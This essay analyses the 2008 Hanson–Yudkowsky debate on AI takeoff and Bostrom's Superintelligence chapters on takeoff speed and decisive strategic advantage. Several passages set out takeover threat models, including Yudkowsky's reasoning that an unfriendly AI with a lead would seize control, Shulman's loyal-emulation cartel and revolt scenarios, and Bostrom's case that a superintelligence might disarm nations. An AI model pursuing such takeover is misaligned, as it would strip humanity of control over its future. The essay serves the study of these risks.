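By Hanson's account of 18 November, he and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10. In his printed reply, Yudkowsky credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good and did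 not correct Hanson's guess. His real figure was probably much higher, since he had called sharp jumps likely in his 2008 chapter.

Later summaries tend to describe the dispute as one about speed. *Superintelligence 6*, another post for the reading group on Bostrom's book, presents it as an argument over the plausibility of a fast takeoff, among other things. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual AI revolution, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson's view was gradual only by comparison with Yudkowsky's. He counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that the next transition would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month. An economy that doubles monthly is 4,096 times larger after a year. Although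 he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would break, he was plainly willing to believe in explosive growth. He doubted that one project would capture most of it.

### The inventor of the mouse

Hanson began with a thought experiment about a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. The firm plans to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and end the secrecy only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

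The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help people think, including the thinking that goes into better computers. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the century's most powerful invention earlier than almost anyone, and he had skilled people working on exactly the loop in the UberTool story. But in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have succeeded even if he could have traveled forward in time to see modern software, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why, if UberTool is implausible, anyone should believe the same story about a small team of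 AIs or a single one.

Yudkowsky's first reaction was to wonder how anyone could take over the world with a mouse. After reading part of Engelbart's 1962 paper, he argued more carefully that the tools did not help with the part of the work that mattered. Cutting and pasting saves a writer some typing, but her brain still has to produce the arguments. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the labour tenfold, a hoped-for gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent. His team also did not make most of the progress it depended on. Yudkowsky imagined a group whose tools make it 50 per cent more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10 per cent and then another of 1 per cent, while the outside world has a thousand times as many brains. Together, those gains make the group 1.67 times as productive, so the outside world still outproduces it by about 600 to one.

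Yudkowsky thought an AI would be different because it could take over the thinking that produced improvements, and so improve that thinking too.

Both men can therefore explain why Engelbart failed, so his case does little to decide between them. It shows that an early and correct vision of self-improving tools isn't enough to pull ahead. Hanson's point about small insights would also apply to an AI that needed thousands of them from outside, but not to one that could produce them faster than the rest of the world combined.

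### How far ahead does the best competitor finish?

Hanson next asked a more general question. When several firms race to build the next lawnmower or mobile phone, how much better will the best one be than the second best? He eventually listed fifteen influences on the size of this gap. It widens when competitors have unequal resources, when winning one round helps with the next, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows when information leaks, firms share standards or suppliers, and governments enforce antitrust law. Yudkowsky accepted the list and suggested additions. The ones he cared about most were how differently the competitors are built and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement.

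Hanson notes that as the number of competitors grows, the best one's lead over the average grows but its lead over the second best shrinks. Suppose each competitor's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. With three competitors, the best beats both the second best and the midpoint of the scale by 25 points on average. With 99, it beats the midpoint by 49 points and the second best by one. A single agent needs a wide lead over the runner-up to dominate, so more competitors ought to make dominance less likely. But this result depends on the scores having a ceiling. If most designs achieve little and a rare one achieves a vast amount, extra competitors need not narrow the gap at all. Much of the debate was in effect about which of these two cases AI development would resemble.

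Hanson thought the historical record showed the gap between winners and losers shrinking. The form of life that exists today seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but farming and industry produced much smaller gaps. He attributed this mainly to innovations leaking to competitors. Farmers could copy what they saw their neighbours do, whereas chimpanzees could not copy the genes behind the human brain.

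Yudkowsky presented the case of human evolution as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic, who have never seen intelligence before and are watching early hominids. The Skeptic sees no reason why the hominids should leave chimpanzees behind, since the two share 95 per cent of their genome. The Skeptic expects chimpanzees to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas, and adds that, by the law of comparative advantage, trade is worthwhile even with a partner who is worse at everything. The Believer, who turned out to be right about the hominids, replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee may take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return is worth.

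Hanson did not dispute the history, but he drew a different lesson from it. Hominids pulled ahead of other species because useful genes rarely cross between species. Among humans, innovations spread by imitation and conversation as well as by conquest, which has limited how much the first to have an idea could gain from it. The question for AI was therefore what would stop improvements from spreading. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, because an intelligence explosion would consist mostly of rewrites to the software that does the thinking, and people can't install better algorithms in their own brains.

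That establishes a barrier between AIs and humans but not among AIs, as Hanson pointed out at once. He asked why, in a society with several AIs, one AI's discovery would not soon reach the others. Yudkowsky answered a few days later, in a comment on nanotechnology. He argued that AIs' minds would be organised differently, so they would have trouble using each other's improvements. AI projects already had much less in common than nanotechnology projects did, and even ordinary AI systems shared very little of what they had learned. He also expected larger gaps between AI projects because so much would depend on insight. He then allowed that many unfriendly AIs might trade with one another, keep pace, take off together and still destroy the biosphere.

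Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the claim that AIs can't easily share what they know. He supported it with the state of the field in 2008, but Hanson read the same field differently. Hanson's example was Cyc, a huge store of hand-written common-sense knowledge that Douglas Lenat had spent years building. In the 1980s Lenat had also written Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. Lenat came away from Eurisko believing that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and that researchers overrate the design of the program. Hanson found this reasonable, and he expected any serious AI project to translate Cyc's knowledge into its own format and use it. If that kind of knowledge is the bottleneck, one brilliant redesign will not advance a project much, and other projects can use what it does gain.

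Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. But in the LessWrong thread *hard takeoff*, a commenter accuses Yudkowsky of making the mistake he disliked in Cyc, which was to assume that most of an AI's intelligence will be "written in the code". The commenter is replying to Yudkowsky's prediction of a discontinuity when an AI understands AI theory as well as human researchers do. An AI could reach that point and still need a great deal of knowledge that it can only gather slowly, or it could already have the knowledge and lack only the design, and neither man had evidence to settle which.

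In a December post on locality, Yudkowsky listed the futures that his view allowed and those it ruled out. It allowed an explosion from a system that its makers only half understood, which he considered the nightmare. It also allowed, as a less likely outcome, an AI that its programmers push smoothly up to ordinary human level because it has too little insight to push itself. He ruled out an AI that improves itself to the level of a very clever human and then stops. He also ruled out a large population of specialised AIs that trade skills and take off together, with none able to do the work alone, which was roughly what he took Hanson to expect. The second exclusion again depends on sharing being difficult, because if it were easy, the economy of AIs would have a thousand times the resources of any member.

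### Doing everything in-house

Yudkowsky argued that a project could pull ahead of the rest of the world only if it stopped depending on it. He made this argument at length about nanotechnology, which he considered a simpler and less worrying case than AI. People constantly used computers to design better ones, but no firm or country had cornered the computer revolution. Even the best software company had to buy its chips and electricity from others, so it could not speed up those parts of its own progress. A nanotechnological factory could make its own spare parts and solar cells, and a group that does more for itself can feed more of its gains back into further gains.

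Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology would bring a gradual ascent with no sudden military advantage, chiefly because engineers would still have to design and debug everything. By one published estimate, replicating machines could in principle cover the Earth in two days, but a group with a week's lead would still need time to design weapons. Self-replication also comes in degrees. One country's machines might make 90 per cent of their own parts while another's make 50, and everyone would still have nuclear missiles.

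Yudkowsky then added emulated researchers, in a scenario where nanotechnology is already mature and several states are racing to run scanned human minds on computers. One succeeds a day before the others. If its emulations think ten thousand times faster than people, they live through more than a year in the first hour. They use that time to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, and the second hour gives them eleven years. Even a fifty-minute lead would give a team almost a year of research before its rivals caught up. Yudkowsky said he did not believe in this scenario, because he expected someone to build an unfriendly AI first. He used it to argue that races become less stable as each competitor brings more of its supply chain and research in-house. The claim is conditional and fairly careful, since he allowed that something else might keep such a world stable. The world has, after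 all, survived missiles that arrive in minutes, which would have surprised the Victorians.

Hanson answered with parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He argued that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient units, perhaps because humans evolved in small tribes that were self-sufficient. They picture space colonies like this, though colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants to build those. He thought a local singularity was another of these dreams. It requires a field that can advance without progress in other fields, and a small group that can keep producing advances in it at will. Groups that trade become more capable than small isolated groups, though isolated groups also improve over time.

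Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer does nearly all its work on its own processor, even though sending data to a distant specialised machine costs almost nothing. Hanson agreed that production would become more automatic but saw no reason for it to become more local. He suggested that each group might automate one stage and send the results to the next.

Hanson's argument is a good objection to any claim that self-sufficiency comes naturally. It is weaker against an AI that has already outgrown its suppliers, because the gains from trade depend on partners having something to offer. His essay makes the early stage, when the AI is still weaker than the economy it would have to leave, harder to believe in, but it doesn't show that an AI could never outgrow its suppliers.

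### Copies of the best engineers

Hanson thought brain emulations would probably come before hand-coded AI, in about two to six decades, so he described in detail how teams would compete to build them. He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Because there are few ways to emulate a brain, rivals could switch to whatever worked, and he doubted the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The first emulations would be expensive. Making them cheap would take thousands of minor improvements, and the first team to succeed might not be the first to sell them. The leader could earn trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he could not see anyone taking over without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

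Shulman replied that emulation makes a new kind of cartel possible. A project could scan a few capable and loyal engineers and run a million copies of each, all starting with the same aims. It could test the copies' loyalty, destroying some in the process if necessary, and restore them from saved versions whenever they drifted from those aims. He expected a government to intervene in such a firm. A state could seize the technology, turn the national server farms over to it, and end up with a singleton that had the values of the national project. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay loyal, remarking that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

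Shulman also described the growth of such a project with a small model. Let *s* be the stock of research done so far, *h* the computing hardware available, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h · e(s).

Research improves the software, which lets the same hardware run more researchers, who then do more research. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, research grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth, say from a year to five weeks. If *e* rises faster than that, growth is faster than exponential. Shulman argued that steady growth needs a very particular *e*, and that a sudden increase in hardware would disrupt it.

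But the model contains only one project. Two projects with the same hardware and the same proportional returns would keep a constant ratio. The leader therefore wins outright only if it also gets more hardware or its rivals fail to learn what it has learned.

The argument turned to whether the first project could use its lead to gain a bigger one. Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. Being good at making emulations earns a firm money, he argued, but anyone with money can pay for research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its researchers at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail. Hanson said this ignored opportunity cost. If an emulation costs $1 an hour to run and would rent for $10, a firm that uses it for its own research gives up $10 an hour in rent, which is what a rival would pay to hire it.

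Hanson's reply is correct if the leader rents its emulations out. In Shulman's scenario it doesn't, because selling the technology would mean losing sole control of it. Rivals then could not hire emulations at any price, and each dollar of research money would go much further inside the leading firm. Miller separately argued, in Hanson's favour, that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed, so it would at least not run short of funds. Shulman answered that lenders need courts and secure property, which might not survive the transition.

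In a second guest post, Shulman argued that Hanson's own assumptions undermined his peaceful scenario. In a competitive market, each more productive kind of emulation would displace the last, and the losers would lose their hardware and cease to exist. Humans could keep their wealth only if whole populations of emulations accepted this without revolt. If owners could make emulations that obedient, someone could use an obedient population to seize the world. If they couldn't, the emulations would have every reason to take the owners' property. Hanson had pictured the rich living on safely amid vast inequality, as they often have, and had suggested that early projects, chasing profit, wouldn't choose pathologically loyal people to scan. Neither point resolves the dilemma, but Shulman's argument shows only that ordinary property would not survive, since an uprising would not necessarily leave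 one agent in charge.

Miller suggested that Yudkowsky and Hanson might both be right, because perhaps no group would dominate after the first emulations but one would after an intelligence explosion. If a long time separated the two events, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less than they seemed to.

### Which past cases count as evidence

These exchanges rested on a disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had found useful over decades, across many seemingly different cases of innovation and growth. He wrote that every concept leaves out some details, and that the choice of concept depends on the purpose. For example, a hammer's length and the mass of its head matter when working out how hard it hits, but its colour matters when deciding whether to hang it on a wall. In the economists' terms, a single suddenly superpowerful AI was pretty unlikely. Yudkowsky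 relied on concepts he had worked out himself, so Hanson thought Yudkowsky needed to show why others should trust them.

Yudkowsky replied that a trend is safe to extend only while its causes stay the same. Moore's law, the steady growth in chip power, depended on human engineers thinking at human speed. If minds that ran a million times faster replaced them, the old curve would be little use for prediction, though progress would presumably speed up. For truly new events, he recommended picturing the causes and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the support strongly favored one side. He cited the origin of life as a precedent, since an observer who had seen only stars for nine billion years could not have predicted a squirrel by extrapolation.

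In his own account of the causes, Yudkowsky extended his chapter's point about AIs rewriting themselves. Natural selection produced cats and brains, which did not redesign natural selection in turn. He argued that a self-rewriting AI would be the first case in which every part that does the improving could itself be changed.

Hanson tried to test this. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the greatest accelerations in history should coincide with them. Yudkowsky had named sex, writing and science as examples, but the first humans, farming and industry seem to have brought increases in growth of similar size. Writing arrived at roughly the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help anyone farm. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been thinking of farming at all and had never meant to predict growth rates.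 He argued that a better wolf may replace the old wolves without increasing their number, so counting wolves, people or tonnes of grain is a poor way to measure how fast designs improve.

That is a fair point about measurement, but it weakened his own case. Hanson remarked that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed other data to justify his confidence. Yudkowsky said he needed much less data to answer a crude question, such as whether the curves fall in the narrow range that would allow a smooth takeoff, than to predict a doubling time. His argument works only if the range really is narrow.

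### The antiprediction

In December 2008, Yudkowsky tried to show that his view of AI takeoff was an *antiprediction*, a claim that sounds bold but merely denies something specific, such as the claim that a particular lottery ticket will lose. He suggested that a takeoff would need either fewer than 10¹⁵ operations performed one after another, or more than 10¹⁹. At two billion operations a second, that means less than about six days or more than about 158 years. People could watch and respond at a human pace only if the takeoff fell between those limits. He thought this range was a small part of a very large space of possibilities, so nobody should expect a takeoff to fall within it without a special reason.

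Whether the target is small depends on how one measures the range of possible takeoff lengths. Suppose a takeoff could last anywhere from one second to the age of the universe, and that, knowing nothing more, we give every factor of ten the same probability. The range contains 17.6 factors of ten, and the interval from six days to 158 years covers four of them, so it gets 23 per cent. That is less likely than not, but far from negligible. A takeoff of under six days gets 32 per cent and one of over 158 years gets 45 per cent, so on this assumption the most likely of the three outcomes is that nothing dramatic happens within a lifetime.

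Other choices give very different answers. With a range from one hour to a thousand years, still counted in factors of ten, the middle interval gets 58 per cent of the probability. If a takeoff is equally likely to last any number of seconds up to the age of the universe, the chance that it takes less than 158 years is about one in a hundred million. The result depends on the scale, and the argument contains no reason to prefer one scale over another.

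There is also a special reason to expect progress in the middle range, over weeks and years. People work at that pace, and so will an AI's progress for as long as it depends on them to build its chips, run its experiments and approve its budget. The antiprediction is therefore persuasive only for an AI that no longer needs people, and the argument about self-sufficiency had left open whether an AI would reach that point.

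In a summary of Yudkowsky's position at the end of November, Hanson wrote that he found the speed of the AI's improvement hardest to believe, since a doubling time of about an hour was so far out of line with earlier growth. At that speed, other teams would have no time to catch up or react. Yudkowsky later said that his argument did not need a takeoff of hours or days and would still work if it lasted two years. That holds only if the next project is more than two years behind or unable to copy what the leader is doing. With a one-year lead, which was Hanson's estimate for emulation, a rival would be halfway through its own takeoff when the leader finished. The slower the takeoff, the more Yudkowsky's argument depends on the claim that AIs can't share. He seems to have seen this when he joked that "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed,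 and inferred that most takeoffs might be slow enough not to require friendliness, so anyone who expected an exception had to argue for it.

### Whether expecting a winner creates one

Shulman's scenarios alarmed Hanson. On 29 November he published "Total Tech Wars", in which he argued that people can see any new technology as a fight, because some will gain more from it than others. They can then see any fight as a total war, where the other side will never compromise and every resource must go towards beating it. "A total war is a self-fulfilling prophecy", he wrote, because it exists as soon as one substantial group believes in it. If a country thinks its rival will use emulations to conquer the world, it has to try to do so first. The rival notices and reasons the same way, even if the technology doesn't really favour a single winner.

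In Miller's earlier example, the American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone slow down and make emulations safe, but each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Hanson added that governments have a poor record in such races because they tend to enter races they can't win and to overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of coming second. He asked for unusually strong evidence before anyone described AI in these terms.

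Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total war" and preferred "winner-take-all". He defined this by what the winner *could* do. A technology is winner-take-all if, other things being equal, some local group or system tends to end up with the *option* of becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Whether it uses that option, and how gently, is a separate matter. He then distinguished three kinds of technological landscape:

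- Smooth: nobody comes to dominate, even if the competitors keep their discoveries to themselves.
- Somewhat steep: if they don't share, one of them pulls ahead through compound growth; if they do, the leader controls too little of the progress to dominate.
- With cliffs, or with progress that is hard to share: even after everyone has shared everything up to some moment, the next discovery gives one participant the option of taking over.

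Hanson's prophecy can be self-fulfilling only in the somewhat steep landscape, where the outcome depends on whether people trust each other enough to share. In a smooth landscape, a government that hoards its discoveries merely wastes money, and in a landscape with cliffs, goodwill doesn't remove the cliffs. Yudkowsky thought the landscape was probably somewhat steep for nanotechnology and had cliffs for AI.

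This is the clearest thing either of them wrote about what was at stake, and it limits Hanson's objection. But Yudkowsky gave it as a framework, and where AI falls within it depends on the earlier arguments about insight and sharing. Hanson said that an argument from the landscape might work but that he had not yet seen one. The framework also omits that governments act on what they believe about the landscape. If the landscape for AI is in fact smooth but two powers are convinced that it has cliffs, they may still go to war over AI, and the harm would go beyond wasted money.

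Yudkowsky offered a simple calculation for an AI that did get the option of taking over. An unfriendly AI with a decisive lead gets 10 units of what it values by sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 by taking over the universe, so it takes over. The figures are invented, but the conclusion isn't very sensitive to them. If a failed attempt were worth nothing, the AI should try whenever its chance of success exceeded 1 per cent. It would need better odds if rivals could punish it severely for failing. The calculation assumes that one AI has already pulled ahead, and Hanson's doubts were about the stage before that.

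Hanson readily agreed that if one AI really could take off in that way, and nobody could stop others from trying, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with a friendly one. He said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition on those assumptions. His remaining worry was that telling the world you are building an AI that will take it over sounds like a declaration of war. He thought this could cause serious conflict for nothing if new AIs could not in fact take over easily. Yudkowsky protested that he was writing a computer program, had not stabbed anyone, and cooperated with the world whenever he went shopping.

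Yudkowsky and Hanson also hoped for different futures, which is not evidence about what AI will do but may have made each more suspicious of the other's forecast. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton abhorrent. He shared Bostrom's fear of arms races and a wasteful race for space, and added that nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in a remote star system. Hanson agreed it was not obvious that people would reject a singleton if they could choose its character, but he feared the war it might take to create one.

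### What kind of claim each of them made

Hanson was forecasting. He put a number on an event he described and supported it by citing past growth, leaks and the advantages of trade. Yudkowsky gave no number, at least in these exchanges, but he too argued about what would happen. When he placed AI in the landscape with cliffs, he said that it lay there "naturally" and that avoiding a single winner would take special effort. In his chapter he had called this the conservative assumption for a designer to make, but he did not say so here. His list of excluded futures also suggests that he was forecasting, because a planner who only wants to be prepared has no need to rule anything out.

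Hanson argued against assuming a single winner because a false belief in one could start a war. He did not weigh this risk against the harm from the opposite mistake, which is to expect many comparable AIs and meet one that nobody can control. But he still wanted some people to work on friendly AI, even though he gave Yudkowsky's scenario less than a 1% chance.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated live in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Hanson, who opposed it, wrote afterwards that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the design of thinking were. If a few of them mattered more than everything else the field knew, the team that found one might pull ahead of the others.

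Yudkowsky had also said that if he was wrong, and minds could not improve themselves fast enough to take over, he would hope for a constitution among uploads, with ultimate control held by a majority. He asked Hanson what he, in turn, would work for if large local jumps proved possible. Hanson first answered that he would fight if there were a total war.

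## Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014: a chain of conditional claims with odds attached

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) takes the question on which Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed and breaks it into steps. In chapter 4 he asks how quickly a machine would improve once it reached human level. In chapter 5 he asks whether this would put one project far enough ahead to control the world, and whether the project would use its lead. He answers in words such as "likely" and "probably", never in numbers, and most of his answers depend on an earlier one.

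Bostrom thinks human-level AI is "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, but he does not claim that it is near. Most of the book is about what happens after it arrives. He mentions Hanson's extrapolation from past growth but puts little weight on it.

### Slow, moderate and fast

In Bostrom's scheme, a takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools of 2014. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. Between these points, the machine may pass the *crossover*, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

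A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People can try different approaches, train experts and negotiate treaties, and most of what they prepared beforehand will be obsolete by the end. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which is long enough to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and everything depends on preparations that people have already made. (In chapter 5 he stretches "fast" to include weeks.)

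Bostrom grants that history favours a slow takeoff. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, so there is no precedent for a faster change on that scale. He still calls a slow takeoff "improbable" and writes: "If and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive." By the end of the chapter he softens this, saying that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely" but a slow one "cannot be excluded". A three-year takeoff would fit the later wording much better than the earlier one, and the difference matters a great deal for whether rivals can keep up.

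### Effort divided by resistance

The argument for speed starts from a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

*Optimization power* is the design effort spent improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to improvement, which can rise or fall as the system improves. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard and the last few pieces are easy again.

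Bostrom calls the relation "merely qualitative" because there are no agreed units for intelligence or design effort. It is also true by definition, since recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by progress, so no observation could refute it. It is useful for separating the question of whether effort will grow from the question of whether progress will become harder.

Bostrom is more confident that the effort going into improving the system would grow. A system that reached human level would attract money, researchers and computing power. After the crossover, the machine would supply most of the effort, so each gain in its ability would increase the effort going into the next one.

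Bostrom is less sure about recalcitrance, but he gives several reasons why it might fall around human level. A single missing idea might be holding the field back, and the system that incorporated it could jump from below human level to far above. Or a general reasoning module might improve for years without anyone noticing, because a specialised module in the same system still gave better answers. Once the general module overtook the specialised one, the whole system would start improving at the general module's pace.

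A machine might also gain knowledge quickly. If it read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed, it could master the Library of Congress within weeks, provided it had reached human level without already absorbing such material. Computing power might be easy to add as well. A program that runs on one PC could be given thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, although Bostrom notes that one that already needs a supercomputer could not.

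Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's point that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on any scale that also includes mice. His most confident statement is that it will "almost certainly" take longer to build a machine as clever as the village idiot than to make that machine much cleverer than anyone. But AI researchers had been at work since the 1950s, so even a thirty-year takeoff would be consistent with this claim.

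A box in the chapter contains some simple mathematics. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, and suppose that all the effort comes from the system itself, so that optimization power equals *I*. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then

dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = Ae^(t/k),

where *A* is the intelligence at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth. In the other case, recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, and people outside the system supply a constant effort *c*. At first dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom chooses *c* so that the system doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system's own effort equals *c*, and from then on

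dI/dt = (c + I)I.

The next doubling takes 7.5 months. The system is a thousand times more capable just before 18 months, when the formula gives infinity. Bostrom says that physical limits would take effect before then and that both cases are only illustrations.

Bostrom does not work out a case in which progress gets much harder. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, it cancels the machine's growing optimization power and dI/dt is constant. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, even though the machine is doing all the work on itself. The feedback Bostrom describes makes a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be, which is all he claims for it in the box. Whether the takeoff takes days or decades depends on a curve that he admits is "not yet well characterized".

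In October 2014, Katja Grace's online reading group on the book discussed this step. Grace asked why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when money, which people can also invest to get more of, tends to grow steadily. A participant, SilentCal, replied that improving one's own mind would be an entirely new field of investment, and that modern growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. This reply allows for a very fast economy but does not address who would own it.

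Grace also pointed out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The objection is good where the leader depends on published research and purchased chips. It is weaker where the leader's own staff do most of the work, because that work also comes from outside the machine but may not benefit rivals.

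### The size of the lead

In Bostrom's account, whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on two things, the speed of the takeoff and the project's lead over the next one. He considers it "highly unlikely" that two projects would be close enough to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. For a moderate takeoff, he thinks "it could easily go either way". For a slow one, he considers it "highly likely" that several projects would go through it in parallel.

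An example with invented figures shows why the speed of takeoff matters. Suppose an AI's capability doubles ten times at an even pace during takeoff, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. If the takeoff lasts *T* years, and *T* is at least half a year, the leader is at most 2^(5/T) times as capable as its rival. If the takeoff takes less than half a year, the leader finishes before the rival starts, so its lead reaches the full ten doublings.

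| Length of takeoff | Leader's peak advantage over the rival |
|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.4 times |
| Two years | 5.7 times |
| One year | 32 times |
| Three months | about 1,000 times |

The head start is six months in every row. A large firm might have a 1.4-fold advantage over a slightly smaller one, but a thousandfold advantage has few precedents between serious competitors.

The pace can vary during a takeoff. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, and the rival is again six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover. If we put three of our ten doublings into the first nine months and seven into the last three, the leader's peak advantage is 256 times, instead of 32 at an even pace. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a hill, who move further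 apart as the first goes over the top. He calls such an outcome "a serious possibility" and concludes that the leader might win even if the takeoff isn't fast.

These calculations leave out most of what rivals could do. They don't account for the second project spying on the first, copying it, or working harder after learning that a takeoff is possible. They also leave out the possibility that the laggards form a coalition or that a government seizes the leader's computers. The leader's advantage is also temporary unless the leader uses it or keeps growing, because the rival finishes its own takeoff six months later.

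Bostrom accepts that copying usually helps followers, but argues that a follower too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries. He adds that an AI's parts would be loyal to the whole, so a competitor would have no disgruntled employee to bribe. In an endnote he concedes that a self-improving AI might be especially easy to steal, since a thief could carry it on a portable memory device. One such theft would cut a six-month gap to almost nothing, so the possibility deserved a place in the main argument.

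The table compares the leader with one rival, but a decisive strategic advantage requires beating everyone. Members of Grace's group considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The bottom row of the table could therefore describe a project that is far ahead of its nearest competitor but still can't defy the major powers.

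A participant, diegocaleiro, objected that the project would not need to outproduce everyone. It might steal what others made, overpower a few well-chosen targets such as the largest armies, or damage its opponents' ability to act together. Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war, so he thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with seizing theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise. Otherwise, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional".

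### Gaps in past technology races

To find out how far apart AI projects might be, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted. The first country led the second by very roughly these intervals:

- the fission bomb, 49 months;
- the fusion bomb, 36 months;
- satellite launch, 4 months;
- human spaceflight, 1 month;
- the intercontinental ballistic missile, 4 months;
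- missiles with several independently targeted warheads, 60 months.

He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Under the table's assumptions, a one-month lead in a one-year takeoff would make the leader only 1.8 times as capable as its rival, while a lead of a year or more would make it the full 1,024 times as capable. This short list includes both kinds of lead, which supports his view that a moderate takeoff may or may not leave one project dominant.

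Six races is a small sample, and the gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in 1953 and one that drew most of its power from fusion in 1955. The 36-month figure fits only the later date. All six races were between two superpowers and required rockets, reactors or warheads. Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may be a closer parallel to AI, and he notes that British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of modern encryption several years before academics published them. None of the leads on his list enabled one country to take over the world.

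The gaps between leaders and followers have shrunk over longer periods. China once kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, and Bostrom allows that surveillance and globalisation may reduce typical lags further. He expects a lower limit, because a rival that sees the leader succeed with a better approach may still need many months to switch. In an endnote he agrees with Hanson that a large field of competitors would bring the first two closer together, but he expects only a handful of serious contenders.

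### Why the United States did not take over the world

A project able to dominate the world might choose not to. Bostrom compares such a project to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. He thinks the country may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to gain one. It could have threatened to destroy the industry of any country that began a nuclear programme, and Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann spoke in favour of threatening or launching a first strike. Alternatively, it could have given up its monopoly in exchange for a United Nations with no vetoes and sole control of nuclear weapons. The American government tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch plan. Stalin, who could see that the Soviet Union would be outvoted, rejected it.

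Bostrom lists what holds human organisations back. Few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and no state would risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. People also obey rules and act out roles, and they have seen revolutions go wrong. Conspirators have reason to fear one another, because if sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can afterwards do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Finally, conquest by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm.

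An AI might differ on every count. Both of the gambles above break even on average, so an agent that valued every unit of territory equally would take them as soon as the odds improved slightly. A superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly, and if it were a single agent it would have no fellow conspirators. With enough technological superiority, it might disarm other nations without killing anyone, or persuade their populations. Bostrom concludes that these considerations point to "an increased likelihood" that a superintelligent power with a large enough advantage would use it to form a singleton, but he does not say how large the increase is.

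Much of this reasoning shows only that an AI *could* lack human restraint. An AI with unlimited appetites is one possible design, and Bostrom discusses in later chapters whether anyone would build it. He also admits in an endnote that if a group of people controlled the AI, they might have the same reasons to distrust one another as other conspirators, unless they found new ways to bind themselves to an agreement.

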